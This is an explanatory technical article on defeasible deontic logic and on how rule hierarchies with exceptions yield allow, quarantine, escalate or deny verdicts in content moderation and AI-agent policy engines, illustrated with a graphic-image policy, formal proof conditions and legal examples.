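# Defeasible deontic rules and allow, quarantine, escalate or deny verdicts in automated AI decisions

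## Rules with exceptions in automated decisions

A deontic rule states what is obligatory, forbidden or permitted. It is defeasible if it gives way when a stronger rule applies to the same case. Statutes and company policies are full of defeasible deontic rules, and software now applies many of them without a person reading each case. Social media platforms use them to decide whether a post may appear. Companies that run AI agents (programs, usually built around a language model, that act on someone's behalf) use them to decide whether an agent may send an e-mail or issue a refund.

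A very small policy is enough to show why this is harder than it looks. Suppose a platform forbids graphic images, permits them in news reporting, and forbids them again when the caption celebrates the violence:

- **r1**: If an image is graphic, publishing it is forbidden.
- **r2**: If a graphic image is part of news reporting, publishing it is permitted.
- **r3**: If a graphic image in news reporting has a caption that celebrates the violence, publishing it is forbidden.

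A rule joins conditions to a conclusion. Rules r1, r2 and r3 are norms because their conclusions make something obligatory, forbidden or permitted. The rule "An image that shows exposed organs is graphic" is not a norm, because its conclusion only describes the image. An exception is a rule that applies to some of the cases another rule covers, has the opposite conclusion and prevails in those cases. So r2 is an exception to r1, and r3 is an exception to r2.

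Real policies have more levels of exceptions. Meta's *Violent and Graphic Content*, the policy for Facebook and Instagram, puts imagery of a violent death behind a warning screen and limits it to adults. Meta removes the same imagery if someone adds a sadistic remark, but drops that ban if the imagery shows self-defence or a medical setting. After the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, the broadcaster KEYT reported that Meta was labelling footage of the shooting as sensitive and removing posts that glorified it, which is close to r2 and r3. According to Fortune (2025), YouTube was removing some graphic footage that lacked sufficient context. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, said that many platforms exempt newsworthy video and that these exemptions leave a great deal to interpretation.

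### Why plain "if, then" statements fail

A news account might post a photograph of the aftermath of a shooting, with a caption that cheers the gunman on. This post meets the conditions of all three rules. In classical logic, the conclusion of an "if, then" statement always follows when its conditions are true, so r1 and r3 yield "forbidden" and r2 yields "permitted". Georg Henrik von Wright's *Deontic Logic* (1957) defines "forbidden" as "not permitted", so the rules together imply that the post is both permitted and not permitted.

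Adding r3 does not remove the contradiction, because it adds a second proof of "forbidden" and leaves the proof of "permitted" in place. A sober news photograph also produces a contradiction, since r1 and r2 already conflict over it. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so a single news photograph would let the software prove that any other post on the platform is both forbidden and permitted.

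The computer scientist Raymond Reiter described the same problem in *On Reasoning by Default* (1978), using birds as an example. Birds fly, penguins are birds, and penguins do not fly. If these are written as plain logical statements, they contradict one another as soon as a penguin exists.

The obvious repair is to write the exceptions into r1. It then forbids an image that is graphic and is not a piece of news reporting with a non-celebratory caption, and r2 needs a matching proviso. With three rules this works, and the result is consistent. Now add something like Meta's allowance for self-defence. The condition of r1 becomes:

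> graphic, and not (news reporting, and not (celebratory caption, and not self-defence))

The policy's maintainer has to edit this formula whenever anyone adds an exception at any depth, and has to change r2 to match. The list of exceptions is never complete. In 1982 the AI researcher Marvin Minsky argued that logic was unsuited to common sense, partly because the exceptions to "birds can fly" include whatever anyone might think of. John McCarthy drafted *A Bird Can Fly* (1982) in reply, to show that one method of non-monotonic reasoning could meet the challenge.

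A more serious problem than length is that the rewritten rule applies only when the software can establish that no exception holds, and often it can't. In Reiter's example, we know only that Tweety is a bird. To prove that she flies, we would first have to prove that she is not a penguin, not an ostrich and so on, and we have no information about that. Similarly, when an image arrives with no caption or account history, the software can detect that it is graphic but cannot show that it falls outside news reporting. The rewritten r1 therefore does not apply, and neither does r2, so the image ends up with no status, although the policy's writers plainly wanted it prohibited.

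Ordinary code can handle these exceptions by testing conditions in order. It first forbids any graphic image with a celebratory caption, otherwise permits news reporting, and otherwise forbids anything graphic. This gives the right answers for r1 to r3, but only because "otherwise" treats a condition as false when the software has merely failed to establish it, which classical logic does not allow. Reiter made this point about the programming languages of the 1970s. In PROLOG, for instance, "not" means "not provable", so programs written in it were already reasoning by default. The order of the tests also ranks the rules, but nobody wrote it down as a ranking, and a second author can easily break it by adding a test.

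### Monotonic and non-monotonic reasoning

Reasoning is monotonic when extra premises never take a conclusion away. Reiter calls this the extension property: if a conclusion follows from a set of premises P, it also follows from every set P′ that contains P. Mathematical proof works this way, since a theorem does not lapse when someone adds an axiom. Reasoning is non-monotonic when a new premise can force the withdrawal of an earlier conclusion. The graphic image needs the second kind:

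| Facts known so far | What the policy's authors intend | What plain "if, then" statements yield |
|---|---|---|
| graphic | forbidden | forbidden |
| graphic, news reporting | permitted | forbidden and permitted |
| graphic, news reporting, celebratory caption | forbidden | forbidden and permitted |

The intended status changes twice as facts are added, even though the earlier facts are all still true. If the rules stay fixed, no monotonic logic can produce the statuses in the middle column.

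Giving up monotonicity can make a theory's conclusions depend on the order in which its rules are applied. Reiter illustrated this with a theory of two rules, in which the first concludes B if A is not provable and the second concludes A if B is not provable. The theory proves only B if the first rule is applied first, and only A if the second is. Reiter called such theories clearly unacceptable. If a platform treated r1 and r2 as bare defaults, each applying unless the opposite conclusion had already been reached, an ordinary news photograph would be forbidden or permitted depending on which rule the software tried first.

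Stating a ranking in which r3 beats r2 and r2 beats r1 removes the dependence on order. Defeasible logic uses such a ranking, called the superiority relation, to settle conflicts between rules. *Stable Normative Explanations* (2023), which applies the logic to norms, notes that it can naturally represent exceptions, exceptions to exceptions, and so on. The three rules can then keep their original short wording.

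### The parts of an automated decision

An automated decision begins with a piece of content or an action that an agent proposes. Agents act through tool calls, which are requests to run a named tool with particular arguments, such as a request to issue a refund of 450 dollars. Before rules can be applied, this raw input must be turned into facts that correspond to their conditions, such as whether the content is graphic, news or celebratory.

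For agents, many of these facts are already structured. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) lists the organisation, the caller's role and identity, the tool, its arguments, the target and a few counts of recent calls. Other facts are harder to establish. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) would also have the system determine whether an instruction came from the person the agent serves or from content the agent retrieved.

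The facts go to the decision engine, which the security literature calls a policy decision point. In *One Policy, Four Interception Points* the engine marks every rule as passed, failed or not applicable and then returns a decision on the call as a whole. Four verdicts cover the possibilities:

- **Allow**: the post appears or the action runs.
- **Quarantine**: the system holds the post or action back until a stated condition is met or a deadline passes.
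- **Escalate**: the decision passes to a person or body with the authority to make it.
- **Deny**: the post does not appear or the action does not run, and the case is closed unless someone appeals.

Many agent systems have three verdicts. *No Decision Without a Record* (Animesh Shaw, 2026) tests an engine that returns ALLOW, DENY or REQUIRE_APPROVAL, where REQUIRE_APPROVAL is a form of escalation.

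A separate component, the enforcement point, puts the verdict into effect. It sits between the agent and its tools, or between the uploaded post and its audience. This division is established enough that the standards body OASIS publishes a common format for exchanges between the component that decides and the one that enforces, the *JSON Profile of XACML 3.0 Version 1.1*. A verdict therefore takes effect only if the enforcement point applies it. Shaw describes an "observe" setting in which the engine records a denial but the call still runs.

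The last part is the record of what the engine decided and on what facts. Shaw's engine writes each decision to a database before it answers. In 70 test runs with injected faults, covering 155,946 requests, Shaw found no decision that had reached a client but was missing from the record. However, the record contained decisions on 287 requests that never got an answer, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the client's two-second deadline. The tests all ran on one laptop, so the counts are weak evidence about other installations, but in any installation a recorded "allow" does not prove that the action took place. The procedure in *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) deals with this by logging the decision and the outcome separately.

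An Instagram case involved all of these parts, and the error came before the rules were applied. *Video after Nigeria church attack* (2022), a decision by the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions, concerns a video of bodies on a church floor after an attack that killed at least 40 people. Meta's software matched the video to a bank of known content and passed it to a classifier, a program that estimates how likely a post is to break a rule. The classifier allowed the video but put a warning screen over it. Three days after the attack, Meta added a nearly identical video to a second bank, whose matches the software removes immediately. Meanwhile, the user had added a caption that called the attack sad, with hashtags about firearms and a game played with mock weapons. The software removed the post, and a human reviewer upheld the removal.

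After the Board took up the appeal, Meta concluded that the video in the second bank had broken no rule and removed it from the bank. Meta still defended taking down the post, now on the ground that the hashtags could be read as glorifying violence. A majority of the Board disagreed and ordered Meta to restore the post behind a warning screen, while a minority found the hashtags sadistic. They disagreed about whether the condition of r3 held, not about whether a rule like r3 outranks one like r2. The Board added that Meta's internal definition of a "sadistic remark" was broader than common usage. Perfect logic in a decision engine would not have prevented the mistaken match or settled the disagreement over the caption.

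The mistaken match also affected more than the one post. The Board told Meta to restore other content it had removed by mistake and to reverse the resulting penalties against users. Reiter recognized the need for such corrections in 1978, using the example of a travel program that plans a trip from Palo Alto by default and is then told that the traveller starts in Los Angeles. The program can undo the right part of the plan only if it has stored the assumptions behind each conclusion. A moderation record that contains only verdicts lacks the information needed to trace and reverse decisions in this way.

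### Where the two logics come from

Deontic logic is older than the logic of exceptions. Ernst Mally published a symbolic system in 1926, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) treats von Wright as the central early figure for his work from 1951, which includes the paper quoted above in its 1957 reprint. Von Wright took permission as the one undefined notion and derived prohibition and obligation from it. The logic of exceptions came out of artificial intelligence a generation later. Reiter's *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (1979, published as a journal article in 1980) treated default conclusions as beliefs that later observations may overturn. The philosopher Donald Nute developed defeasible logic, which *Governing Governance* (2017) describes as designed for implementation in PROLOG, and edited the volume *Defeasible Deontic Logic* in 1997. Guido Governatori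 and colleagues later extended Nute's logic with rules for obligations and for time. The combination suited law because legal rules often conflict and lawyers already have principles for ranking them. *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences* (2012) maps norms to rules, the evidence in a case to facts, and legal principles to the superiority relation. *Enabling Reasoning with LegalRuleML* (2017) adds obligations that arise when someone has violated another obligation.

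## Defeasible logic and how one rule overrides another

The standard definitions of defeasible logic are those of Antoniou, Billington and colleagues, in *Representation Results for Defeasible Logic*.

### The parts of a defeasible theory

A defeasible theory is a triple D = (F, R, >), where F is a finite set of facts, R is a finite set of rules and > is the superiority relation. Facts and conclusions are literals. A literal is a simple statement, such as "graphic", or its negation, "¬graphic". The opposite of a literal q is written ~q, so if q is "publish" then ~q is "¬publish", and if q is "¬publish" then ~q is "publish".

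Every rule has a label, a set of conditions and one literal as its conclusion. There are three types:

- **Strict rules** (→), such as "emus are birds". If it is certain that Ethel is an emu, it is certain that she is a bird.
- **Defeasible rules** (⇒), such as "birds typically fly". The conclusion follows unless an opposing rule applies and nothing overrules it.
- **Defeaters** (⇝), such as "a heavy animal might not be able to fly". Being heavy does not show that an animal cannot fly, but it is enough to block the conclusion that it can.

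The conclusion of a strict rule is only as certain as the proof of its conditions. If the theory has only a defeasible proof that Ethel is an emu, the strict rule "emus are birds" works like a defeasible rule and can lose to an opposing one. Strict rules do not automatically outrank defeasible rules.

The statement r2 > r1 means r2 overrules r1 when both apply. It has an effect only if the two rules have opposite conclusions. The ranking need not cover every such pair, but it must not contain a cycle. If one rule concludes p, another concludes ¬p and each outranks the other, the theory proves both. Antoniou and colleagues show that without cycles, a theory can prove both p and ¬p only when its facts and strict rules already contradict one another.

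### Four kinds of conclusion

The logic attaches one of four tags to a literal q:

- **+Δq**: q has a definite proof, from facts and strict rules alone.
- **−Δq**: the theory demonstrates that q has no definite proof.
- **+∂q**: q has a defeasible proof.
- **−∂q**: the theory demonstrates that q has no defeasible proof.

The minus sign and the negation sign mean different things. "−∂ publish" means that every attempt to prove "publish" fails, while "+∂ ¬publish" means that there is a proof that the image should not be published. A theory can yield −∂ for both "publish" and "¬publish", in which case it doesn't determine whether the image should be published.

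A proof is a finite sequence of tagged literals, and each line must meet the requirements for its tag, given the lines before it. A line can be +Δq if q is a fact or if all the conditions of some strict rule for q are already tagged +Δ. A line can be −Δq if q is not a fact and every strict rule for q has a condition already tagged −Δ. The second requirement holds trivially if no strict rule concludes q.

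### The condition for +∂

*Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) compares a defeasible proof to an argument. One side puts forward an applicable rule and must then rebut every opposing rule by showing that it does not apply or that a stronger rule defeats it.

In the formal version, A(r) is the set of conditions of rule r, and R[q] is the set of all rules with conclusion q. R_sd[q] contains the strict and defeasible rules in R[q] but not the defeaters. A proof may add +∂q if clause 1 holds, or if clauses 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3 all hold. Every tag in the table must appear earlier in the proof.

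| Clause | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +Δq | q already has a definite proof. |
| 2.1 | ∃r ∈ R_sd[q] ∀a ∈ A(r): +∂a | At least one strict or defeasible rule for q applies. |
| 2.2 | −Δ~q | Facts and strict rules do not prove the opposite. |
| 2.3 | ∀s ∈ R[~q]: 2.3.1 or 2.3.2 | Every rule for the opposite, defeaters included, fails in one of two ways. |
| 2.3.1 | ∃a ∈ A(s): −∂a | The opposing rule does not apply, because one of its conditions has no defeasible proof. |
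| 2.3.2 | ∃t ∈ R_sd[q] ∀a ∈ A(t): +∂a, and t > s | The opposing rule may apply, but a stronger rule for q applies too and overrules it. |

Defeaters appear in clause 2.3 but not in 2.1 or 2.3.2, so they can oppose a conclusion but cannot support it or defend it against opposing rules.

The condition for −∂q is the condition for +∂q with "some" and "every", "and" and "or", and plus and minus swapped. It requires −Δq and at least one of three things: no rule for q applies, the opposite of q has a definite proof, or an opposing rule applies and no applicable rule for q outranks it. Antoniou, Billington and colleagues report in *Embedding Defeasible Logic into Logic Programming* that Billington proved in 1993 that no literal can receive both +∂ and −∂.

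### The image policy, step by step

Deontic operators can mark a conclusion as forbidden or permitted, but plain "publish" and "¬publish" are enough to show how the ranking works. The policy then looks like this:

> r1: graphic ⇒ ¬publish
>
> r2: graphic, news ⇒ publish
>
> r3: graphic, news, celebratory ⇒ ¬publish
>
> r2 > r1, r3 > r2

Suppose first that the only fact is "graphic". The proof runs:

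1. +Δ graphic, because it is a fact.
2. +∂ graphic, by clause 1.
3. −Δ news, because it is not a fact and no strict rule concludes it.
4. −∂ news, because no rule of any type concludes it.
5. −Δ publish, because it is not a fact and no strict rule concludes it.
6. +∂ ¬publish. Rule r1 applies (2.1), line 5 satisfies 2.2, and line 4 removes r2, the only rule for "publish" (2.3.1).

Line 4 avoids the problem that made the rewritten version of r1 fail, because it only requires showing that the theory cannot prove that the image is news. The drawback is that the exception does not apply when that information is missing. If the component that recognises news reporting is switched off, every graphic news photograph stays offline.

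With the fact "news" added, rule r2 applies, so "publish" meets clause 2.1. It also meets clause 2.2, because no strict rule concludes "¬publish". Two rules oppose "publish". Rule r1 applies, but r2 outranks it (clause 2.3.2). Rule r3 does not apply, because it needs a celebratory caption and "celebratory" has the tag −∂, for the same reason that "news" had it before (clause 2.3.1). The theory therefore yields +∂ publish. It also yields −∂ ¬publish, because r2 applies and no applicable rule for "¬publish" outranks it.

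With "celebratory" as a third fact, all three rules apply. Rule r2 is still the only rule for "publish", and r3 outranks it, so the result is +∂ ¬publish. The policy does not need to rank r3 against r1, because they have the same conclusion.

### Two ways to reach no conclusion

Without r2 > r1, the policy would reach no conclusion about publishing the sober news photograph. Rule r1 opposes "publish" and nothing outranks it, so the theory yields −∂ publish. Rule r2 opposes "¬publish" and nothing applicable outranks it, so the theory also yields −∂ ¬publish. *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (Maher, Tachmazidis and colleagues, 2020) shows the same thing with the penguin Tweety: without a statement that the penguin rule outranks the bird rule, the logic cannot conclude whether Tweety flies. When "publish" is left undecided in this way, rules that depend on it do not apply, although some variants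 of the logic carry the doubt through to those rules' conclusions instead.

The other way keeps the ranking and adds a defeater:

> d: context unclear ⇝ ¬publish

If the photograph is graphic, comes from a news account and has an unclear context, d opposes "publish" and no rule for "publish" outranks d, so "publish" is not defeasibly provable (−∂ publish). "¬publish" is not provable either. Rule r1 supports it, but r2 outranks r1, and d cannot support any conclusion. An image that is graphic and unclear but not news remains blocked, because d does not weaken r1.

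Ranking d above r2 would not change this. Clause 2.3.2 allows only strict and defeasible rules to overrule an opponent on behalf of a conclusion, so d, a defeater, cannot restore r1 by defeating r2. Antoniou and colleagues illustrate this with a genetically altered penguin. Birds fly, penguins don't, and a defeater that outranks the penguin rule allows for the possibility that altered penguins do. From these rules, one can conclude neither that the animal flies nor that it doesn't. In an earlier variant of the logic, defeaters could rescue a conclusion, which Antoniou and colleagues consider counterintuitive. The restriction seems right for a moderation policy, since doubt about context is a reason to hold off publishing but does not by itself justify a prohibition.

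A policy author can also override the defeater for trusted news accounts by adding a rule for them that concludes "publish" and outranks both d and r1.

### Team defeat

Clause 2.3.2 lets the rule that overrules an opponent be different from the rule that supports the conclusion in 2.1. The standard example is the platypus, which is a monotreme, has fur, lays eggs and has a bill:

> m1: monotreme ⇒ mammal
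>
> m2: has fur ⇒ mammal
>
> m3: lays eggs ⇒ ¬mammal
>
> m4: has a bill ⇒ ¬mammal
>
> m1 > m3, m2 > m4

No single rule outranks both m3 and m4, but m1 and m2 together overrule every opposing rule, so the logic supports the conclusion that a platypus is a mammal. *Relative Expressiveness of Defeasible Logics* (Maher, 2012) compares this with a version in which one rule must overrule every opponent alone, which yields no positive conclusion about the platypus. The paper also proves that each version can simulate the other, so the choice between them affects how a policy must be written more than what it can express.

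Team defeat suits policies with several independent prohibitions. Suppose the platform also forbids images of identifiable private people (r4) but lifts that ban if the person has consented (r5, with r5 > r4). A graphic news photograph of a consenting private person falls under both r1 and r4, but the news exception overrules r1 and the consent exception overrules r4, so the verdict is "publish". Without team defeat, the policy writer would need another rule for images that are both newsworthy and consented to, and one more for every other combination of exceptions.

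In the same example, the logic reaches no conclusion if the person has not consented. Rule r2 concludes "publish", which conflicts with the privacy ban, r4, and the policy does not rank the two rules. The policy's author presumably wants the ban to hold, since r2 was meant only as an exception to r1. Adding r4 > r2 fixes this without changing the result when the person has consented. An exception to one prohibition conflicts with every other prohibition on the same conclusion, so someone has to rank it against each of them.

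### Circular rules

The logic does not detect loops, so it can leave a conclusion undecided even when a human reader sees at once that nothing supports it. This happens in a theory whose only rule is "p if p". Proving p requires an earlier proof of the rule's condition, which is p itself. Showing that p has no proof is also circular, because the condition must already have a minus tag. If the rule is strict, p gets no tag. If it is defeasible, p gets −Δ, because there is no strict rule for it, but neither +∂ nor −∂.

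*Embedding Defeasible Logic into Logic Programming* gives a condition under which every literal is either defeasibly provable (+∂) or shown not to be (−∂). The condition uses a graph in which a literal and its negation share one point, and an arrow runs from each rule's conclusion to each of its conditions. The condition holds if the graph has no cycles.

A loop in one part of a rule set can block conclusions in another. Suppose we add the rule "a post is news if a news post links to it", and two posts link to each other. Neither post can now get a tag for "news" unless another rule or fact supplies one. If one of the posts contains a graphic image, r1 applies, but proving "¬publish" also requires discarding r2, which requires −∂ news. The prohibition can therefore no longer be proved, even though nobody has shown that the post is news. A decision engine has to check for missing tags as well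 as minus tags.

### Linear time

The logic gains speed by ignoring loops. Maher proved in *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* that a program can compute all the conclusions of a propositional theory, one whose rules contain no variables, in O(N) time. N is the number of symbols in the theory, so doubling the length of the policy roughly doubles the computing time.

The algorithm first replaces the ranking and the defeaters with ordinary rules that have the same effect. It then simplifies the rules by deleting each literal it proves from their conditions, and by deleting every rule that has an unprovable literal as a condition. A rule applies once it has no conditions left, and a literal has no proof once no remaining rule concludes it. The algorithm deletes each condition and each rule at most once, so the total work is proportional to the size of the theory.

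Maher attributes the speed partly to conflict being local. Only ~q can conflict with q, so the rules to compare are known from the start. A version that treats loops as failures would be slower, and Maher expected it to take quadratic time.

The rewriting can increase a theory's size by a large constant factor. Antoniou and colleagues report a factor of 3 for putting the theory into a normal form, 4 for removing the ranking and 3 for removing defeaters. A theory that goes through all three steps, growing by the full factor each time, ends up 36 times its original size.

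Variables are a bigger obstacle. A rule such as "an account is suspect if it shares a device with a suspect account" stands for one propositional rule per pair of accounts. Maher, Tachmazidis and colleagues calculate that with 100,000 named individuals and three variables that appear only in a rule's conditions, a single negative conclusion could require 10¹⁵ checks. They designed a new logic that avoids negative tags and ran it on up to a billion facts. The original result is good enough for most decisions about one post or one tool call, which involve a few dozen facts. Rechecking a whole platform after a policy change is closer to the case with 100,000 individuals.

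### Default logic, ordered lists and probabilities

When a conflict between two rules is unresolved, defeasible logic draws neither conclusion, whereas Reiter's default logic produces extensions, which are alternative sets of beliefs that the facts and defaults support. The usual example is Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican, with the defaults that Quakers are pacifists and Republicans are not. Nixon is a pacifist in one of the two resulting extensions and not in the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, the usual reading of default logic lets a reasoner pick either extension and believe everything in it.

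A more cautious reading of default logic accepts only what all extensions share, but it still differs from defeasible logic. Suppose r1 and r2 are unranked and there are two more rules, "if the image is published, log the decision" and "if it is not published, log the decision". Both extensions contain "log", so cautious default logic accepts it. Maher (2012) points out that defeasible logic does not, because neither condition can be proved. Logging the decision in every case therefore requires a separate rule.

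Both defeasible logic and default logic can use priorities. The philosopher John Horty added them to default logic, and *Reasons as Defaults*, a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, notes that ranking the Quaker default first leaves only one extension. The two logics differ in how hard it is to compute their conclusions. In default logic, finding the conclusions that all extensions share is co-NP-hard even for very simple defaults, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

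Ordered lists, in which the first matching rule decides the case, are closer to what ordinary code does. If all the rules' conditions are plain facts and there are no defeaters, any list that respects the ranking gives the same answer as defeasible logic whenever the logic reaches a conclusion. The first matching rule cannot have lost to a stronger one, because the stronger rule would come earlier in the list. The two methods differ when the logic reaches no conclusion. Suppose an animal has fur and lays eggs but is not a monotreme and has no bill. Rules m2 and m3 conflict, and nobody has ranked them. A list that puts m2 first classifies the animal as a mammal and a list that puts m3 first does not, though both respect every ranking the author stated. A list always returns an answer, so it hides conflicts that its author never considered.

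The tag +∂ does not mean "probable" either. Billington (2026), in *Plausible Reasoning and First-Order Plausible Logic*, studies reasoning with words like "usually" and without numbers, and uses a three-ticket lottery to show the problem with combining likely statements. Ticket 1 will probably lose, and so will ticket 2, but they are unlikely to both lose, because then ticket 3 must win. Billington therefore requires that a logic for plausible reasoning not infer "A and B" just because A and B are each plausible. Standard defeasible logic in effect does infer it, because a rule with two conditions applies once each condition has its own proof. Given "ticket 1 usually loses", "ticket 2 usually loses" and "if both lose, ticket 3 wins", it concludes that ticket 3 wins, even though that is unlikely.

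The same thing can happen with classifiers. If they give each of the three conditions of r3 a 90 per cent probability, and their errors are independent, the probability that all three hold is about 73 per cent. The logic receives only three facts, without the percentages. The system therefore has to account for uncertainty before the facts reach the rules, or in rules written for uncertain cases.

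Some logics interpret "birds fly" as a statement about very high probability. They can derive the priority of more specific rules automatically, which defeasible logic cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a side effect in one of them, called the drowning problem. Once we learn that Tweety is a bird that doesn't fly, we can no longer infer in that logic that she lays eggs. Some philosophers defend this caution, since an animal that is odd in one respect may be odd in others. For written policies it would be a nuisance. A platform that exempts news from r1 probably still wants its rule "put a warning screen over graphic images" to cover the exempted photographs. In defeasible logic the rule still covers them, because r2 does not oppose it.

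### Where the ranking comes from

In the image policy, the ranking settles every conflict, but the logic doesn't determine the ranking. *Reasoning About Priorities in Default Logic* makes this criticism of earlier systems with priorities. Either an engineer had to state all the relevant priorities, which the system then handled outside the logic, or the system ranked rules only by how specific they were.

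Specificity would be enough to rank r1 to r3. The conditions of r3 include those of r2, which include those of r1, so a program could work out the ranking by itself. But specificity is a poor general principle. The philosopher John Pollock rejected it except for certain statistical generalisations, and in law it is only one principle among several. *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences* lists three legal principles, which favour the norm from the higher authority, the later norm and the more specific norm respectively.

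The principle that a higher norm overrides a lower one can conflict with the principle that a specific norm overrides a general one. In the paper's example, Charlie, the immigrant son of an Italian, applies to join the Italian army under a 1992 law. The army rejects the application under Article 51 of the constitution, which is the higher norm. Charlie's lawyer replies that the 1992 law deals specifically with foreigners who enlist to gain citizenship. Both sides agree about the facts, the norms and what the norms mean. They disagree only about which norm outranks the other, and defeasible logic cannot resolve that disagreement.

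*Reasoning About Priorities in Default Logic* proposes stating priorities inside the logical language so that the system can reason about them. Horty does something similar with higher-level defaults. This helps when the priorities follow from general principles, because nobody has to list every pair. But the principles can themselves conflict, so someone still has to decide, for example, whether authority takes precedence over specificity.

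Every alternative to an explicit ranking requires the same decisions and makes them harder to find, which is the best reply to the complaint. Antoniou and colleagues proved that the superiority relation adds no expressive power, since any theory with an acyclic ranking has an equivalent that uses extra rules instead. Nested exceptions and the order of tests in a program also encode a ranking. In Charlie's case, the ranking is a single line, r2 > r1, which Charlie's lawyer can dispute. Because that line is separate, a reviewer can find it, dispute it and change it without touching the rules.

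A ranking can be hard to manage even when each line is readable. *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences* shows that changing a theory's conclusions by altering only its ranking is NP-complete in general. An engineer can therefore compute quickly what a given ranking implies, but may struggle to find one that produces a desired set of outcomes.

Outcomes also depend on factors other than the ranking of the rules. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) used a deontic version of defeasible logic to constrain a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a grid. One rule keeps the cube out of the centre cell, another permits entry when a sign is green, and the permission outranks the prohibition. A robot that treated the rules as binding kept the cube entirely out of illegal cells in 64.7 per cent of runs, 5.9 times as often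 as a robot that ignored them. Adding a safety margin for errors in perception raised the figure to 88.7 per cent. The measured rate also varied greatly with the definition of "in the cell", for instance whether it referred to the cube's centre or its whole footprint.

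## Obligations, prohibitions and permissions that admit exceptions

In plain defeasible logic, the conclusion of rule r2 of the image policy is "publish", which doesn't specify whether the platform may or must publish a graphic news photograph. Deontic logic distinguishes the two with operators. Op means that p is obligatory, Fp that p is forbidden, and Pp that p is permitted.

### Standard deontic logic

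Standard deontic logic, the textbook descendant of the system von Wright proposed in 1951, needs only one basic operator. It usually starts from O and defines the other two. Fp is O¬p, and Pp is ¬O¬p, or "not obligatory not to". It adds three principles to ordinary propositional logic:

- O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If "p implies q" is obligatory and p is obligatory, so is q.
- Op → ¬O¬p. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
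- If logic alone proves p, then Op. Few logicians defend this principle for its own sake, but it keeps the system simple.

The usual way to picture this is to imagine all the ways the world could be and mark some as acceptable. An act is obligatory if it happens in every acceptable world and permitted if it happens in at least one. The second principle then means that there is always at least one acceptable world.

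Under this definition, a permission is only the absence of a prohibition. A cat photograph that no rule mentions therefore has the same status as a war photograph that r2 expressly allows, as long as neither is forbidden.

### Conflicting obligations

Suppose a court orders a platform to preserve a post and a privacy law requires the platform to delete it. Standard deontic logic cannot represent this normative conflict, because "O preserve" and "O ¬preserve" together contradict its principle that nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden.

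Dropping that principle does not help, because the rest of the logic still combines the two obligations into an obligation to both preserve and not preserve the post. Any statement follows from a contradiction, and whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory, so the platform would also be obliged to delete every account it hosts. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this deontic explosion.

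Logicians have blocked the explosion by no longer letting obligations combine, by restricting what follows from them, or by weakening negation. Each of these changes also blocks ordinary inferences. Suppose someone has made incompatible promises about meeting Jones, ought to visit Tom, and ought to give Tom a letter if the visit takes place. None of the three changes supports the conclusion that Tom ought to get the letter, even though it has nothing to do with Jones. Newer systems, called adaptive logics, suspend a principle only for the obligations that conflict, which makes these logics non-monotonic.

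### Chisholm's paradox

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published four sentences that standard deontic logic cannot express together:

1. Jones ought to go and help the neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, Jones tells them so.
3. If Jones does not go, Jones ought not to tell them so.
4. Jones does not go.

The sentences are consistent, and none of them follows from the others. Sentence 3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that applies when someone violates another obligation. Sentence 1 becomes "O go" and sentence 4 becomes "¬go", but every way of writing the two conditionals goes wrong:

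| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(go → tell) | ¬go → O¬tell | Inconsistent: 1 and 2 yield "O tell", while 3 and 4 yield "O¬tell" |
| O(go → tell) | O(¬go → ¬tell) | Redundant: 3 follows from 1 |
| go → O tell | ¬go → O¬tell | Redundant: 2 follows from 4 |

The redundancy comes from the plain "if", which makes a conditional true whenever its condition is false. Jones goes in every acceptable world, so "if Jones does not go, Jones does not tell" is true in all of them. "If Jones does not go, Jones burns the house down" is also true in all of them, so it too counts as obligatory.

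The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives a version in which you ought to keep a promise and, if you break it, you ought to apologise. Even without the ban on conflicting obligations, the logic then yields an obligation to keep the promise and apologise for not keeping it, a result philosophers call the pragmatic oddity.

The contradiction in the first row comes from combining two patterns of inference. Factual detachment lets us infer "q is obligatory" from "p" and "if p, then q is obligatory". Deontic detachment lets us infer it from the same conditional and "p is obligatory". Together, they imply that Jones must tell the neighbours and must not tell them. Most later logics therefore restrict one of the two patterns.

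### Rules that oblige and rules that permit

Defeasible deontic logic relies on factual detachment and replaces the plain "if" with rules. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) uses one arrow for obligations and another for permissions. "Order ⇒O Pay" means that someone who places an order is normally obliged to pay. "Order, Creditor ⇒P ¬Pay" permits customers not to pay if the seller owes them the same amount.

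The tags +∂O and −∂O mean that the theory proves an obligation or shows that it has no proof, and +∂P and −∂P do the same for permissions. The proof conditions follow the pattern of +∂, but they count different rules as opponents:

| To prove | Needs an applicable | Must deal with these rules for ¬q | How an applicable opponent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oq | obligation rule for q | obligation rules, permissive rules and defeaters | An obligation rule loses to any stronger applicable rule for q. A permissive rule or defeater loses only to a stronger obligation rule for q. |
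| Pq | permissive rule for q | obligation rules only | It loses to any stronger applicable rule for q. |

A permissive rule attacks an opposing obligation but not an opposing permission. This matches ordinary usage, since someone can be free to do something and also free not to do it.

The image policy now reads:

> r1: graphic ⇒O ¬publish
>
> r2: graphic, news ⇒P publish
>
> r3: graphic, news, celebratory ⇒O ¬publish
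>
> r2 > r1, r3 > r2

If "graphic" is the only fact, only r1 applies, so the theory proves O¬publish, which means that publishing is forbidden.

With "news" added, r2 overrules r1, so the theory proves "P publish" instead of the prohibition. It also yields −∂O publish, because no rule makes publishing obligatory. The platform may publish the photograph but doesn't have to.

With "celebratory" as a third fact, r3 overrules r2, and the theory proves O¬publish again.

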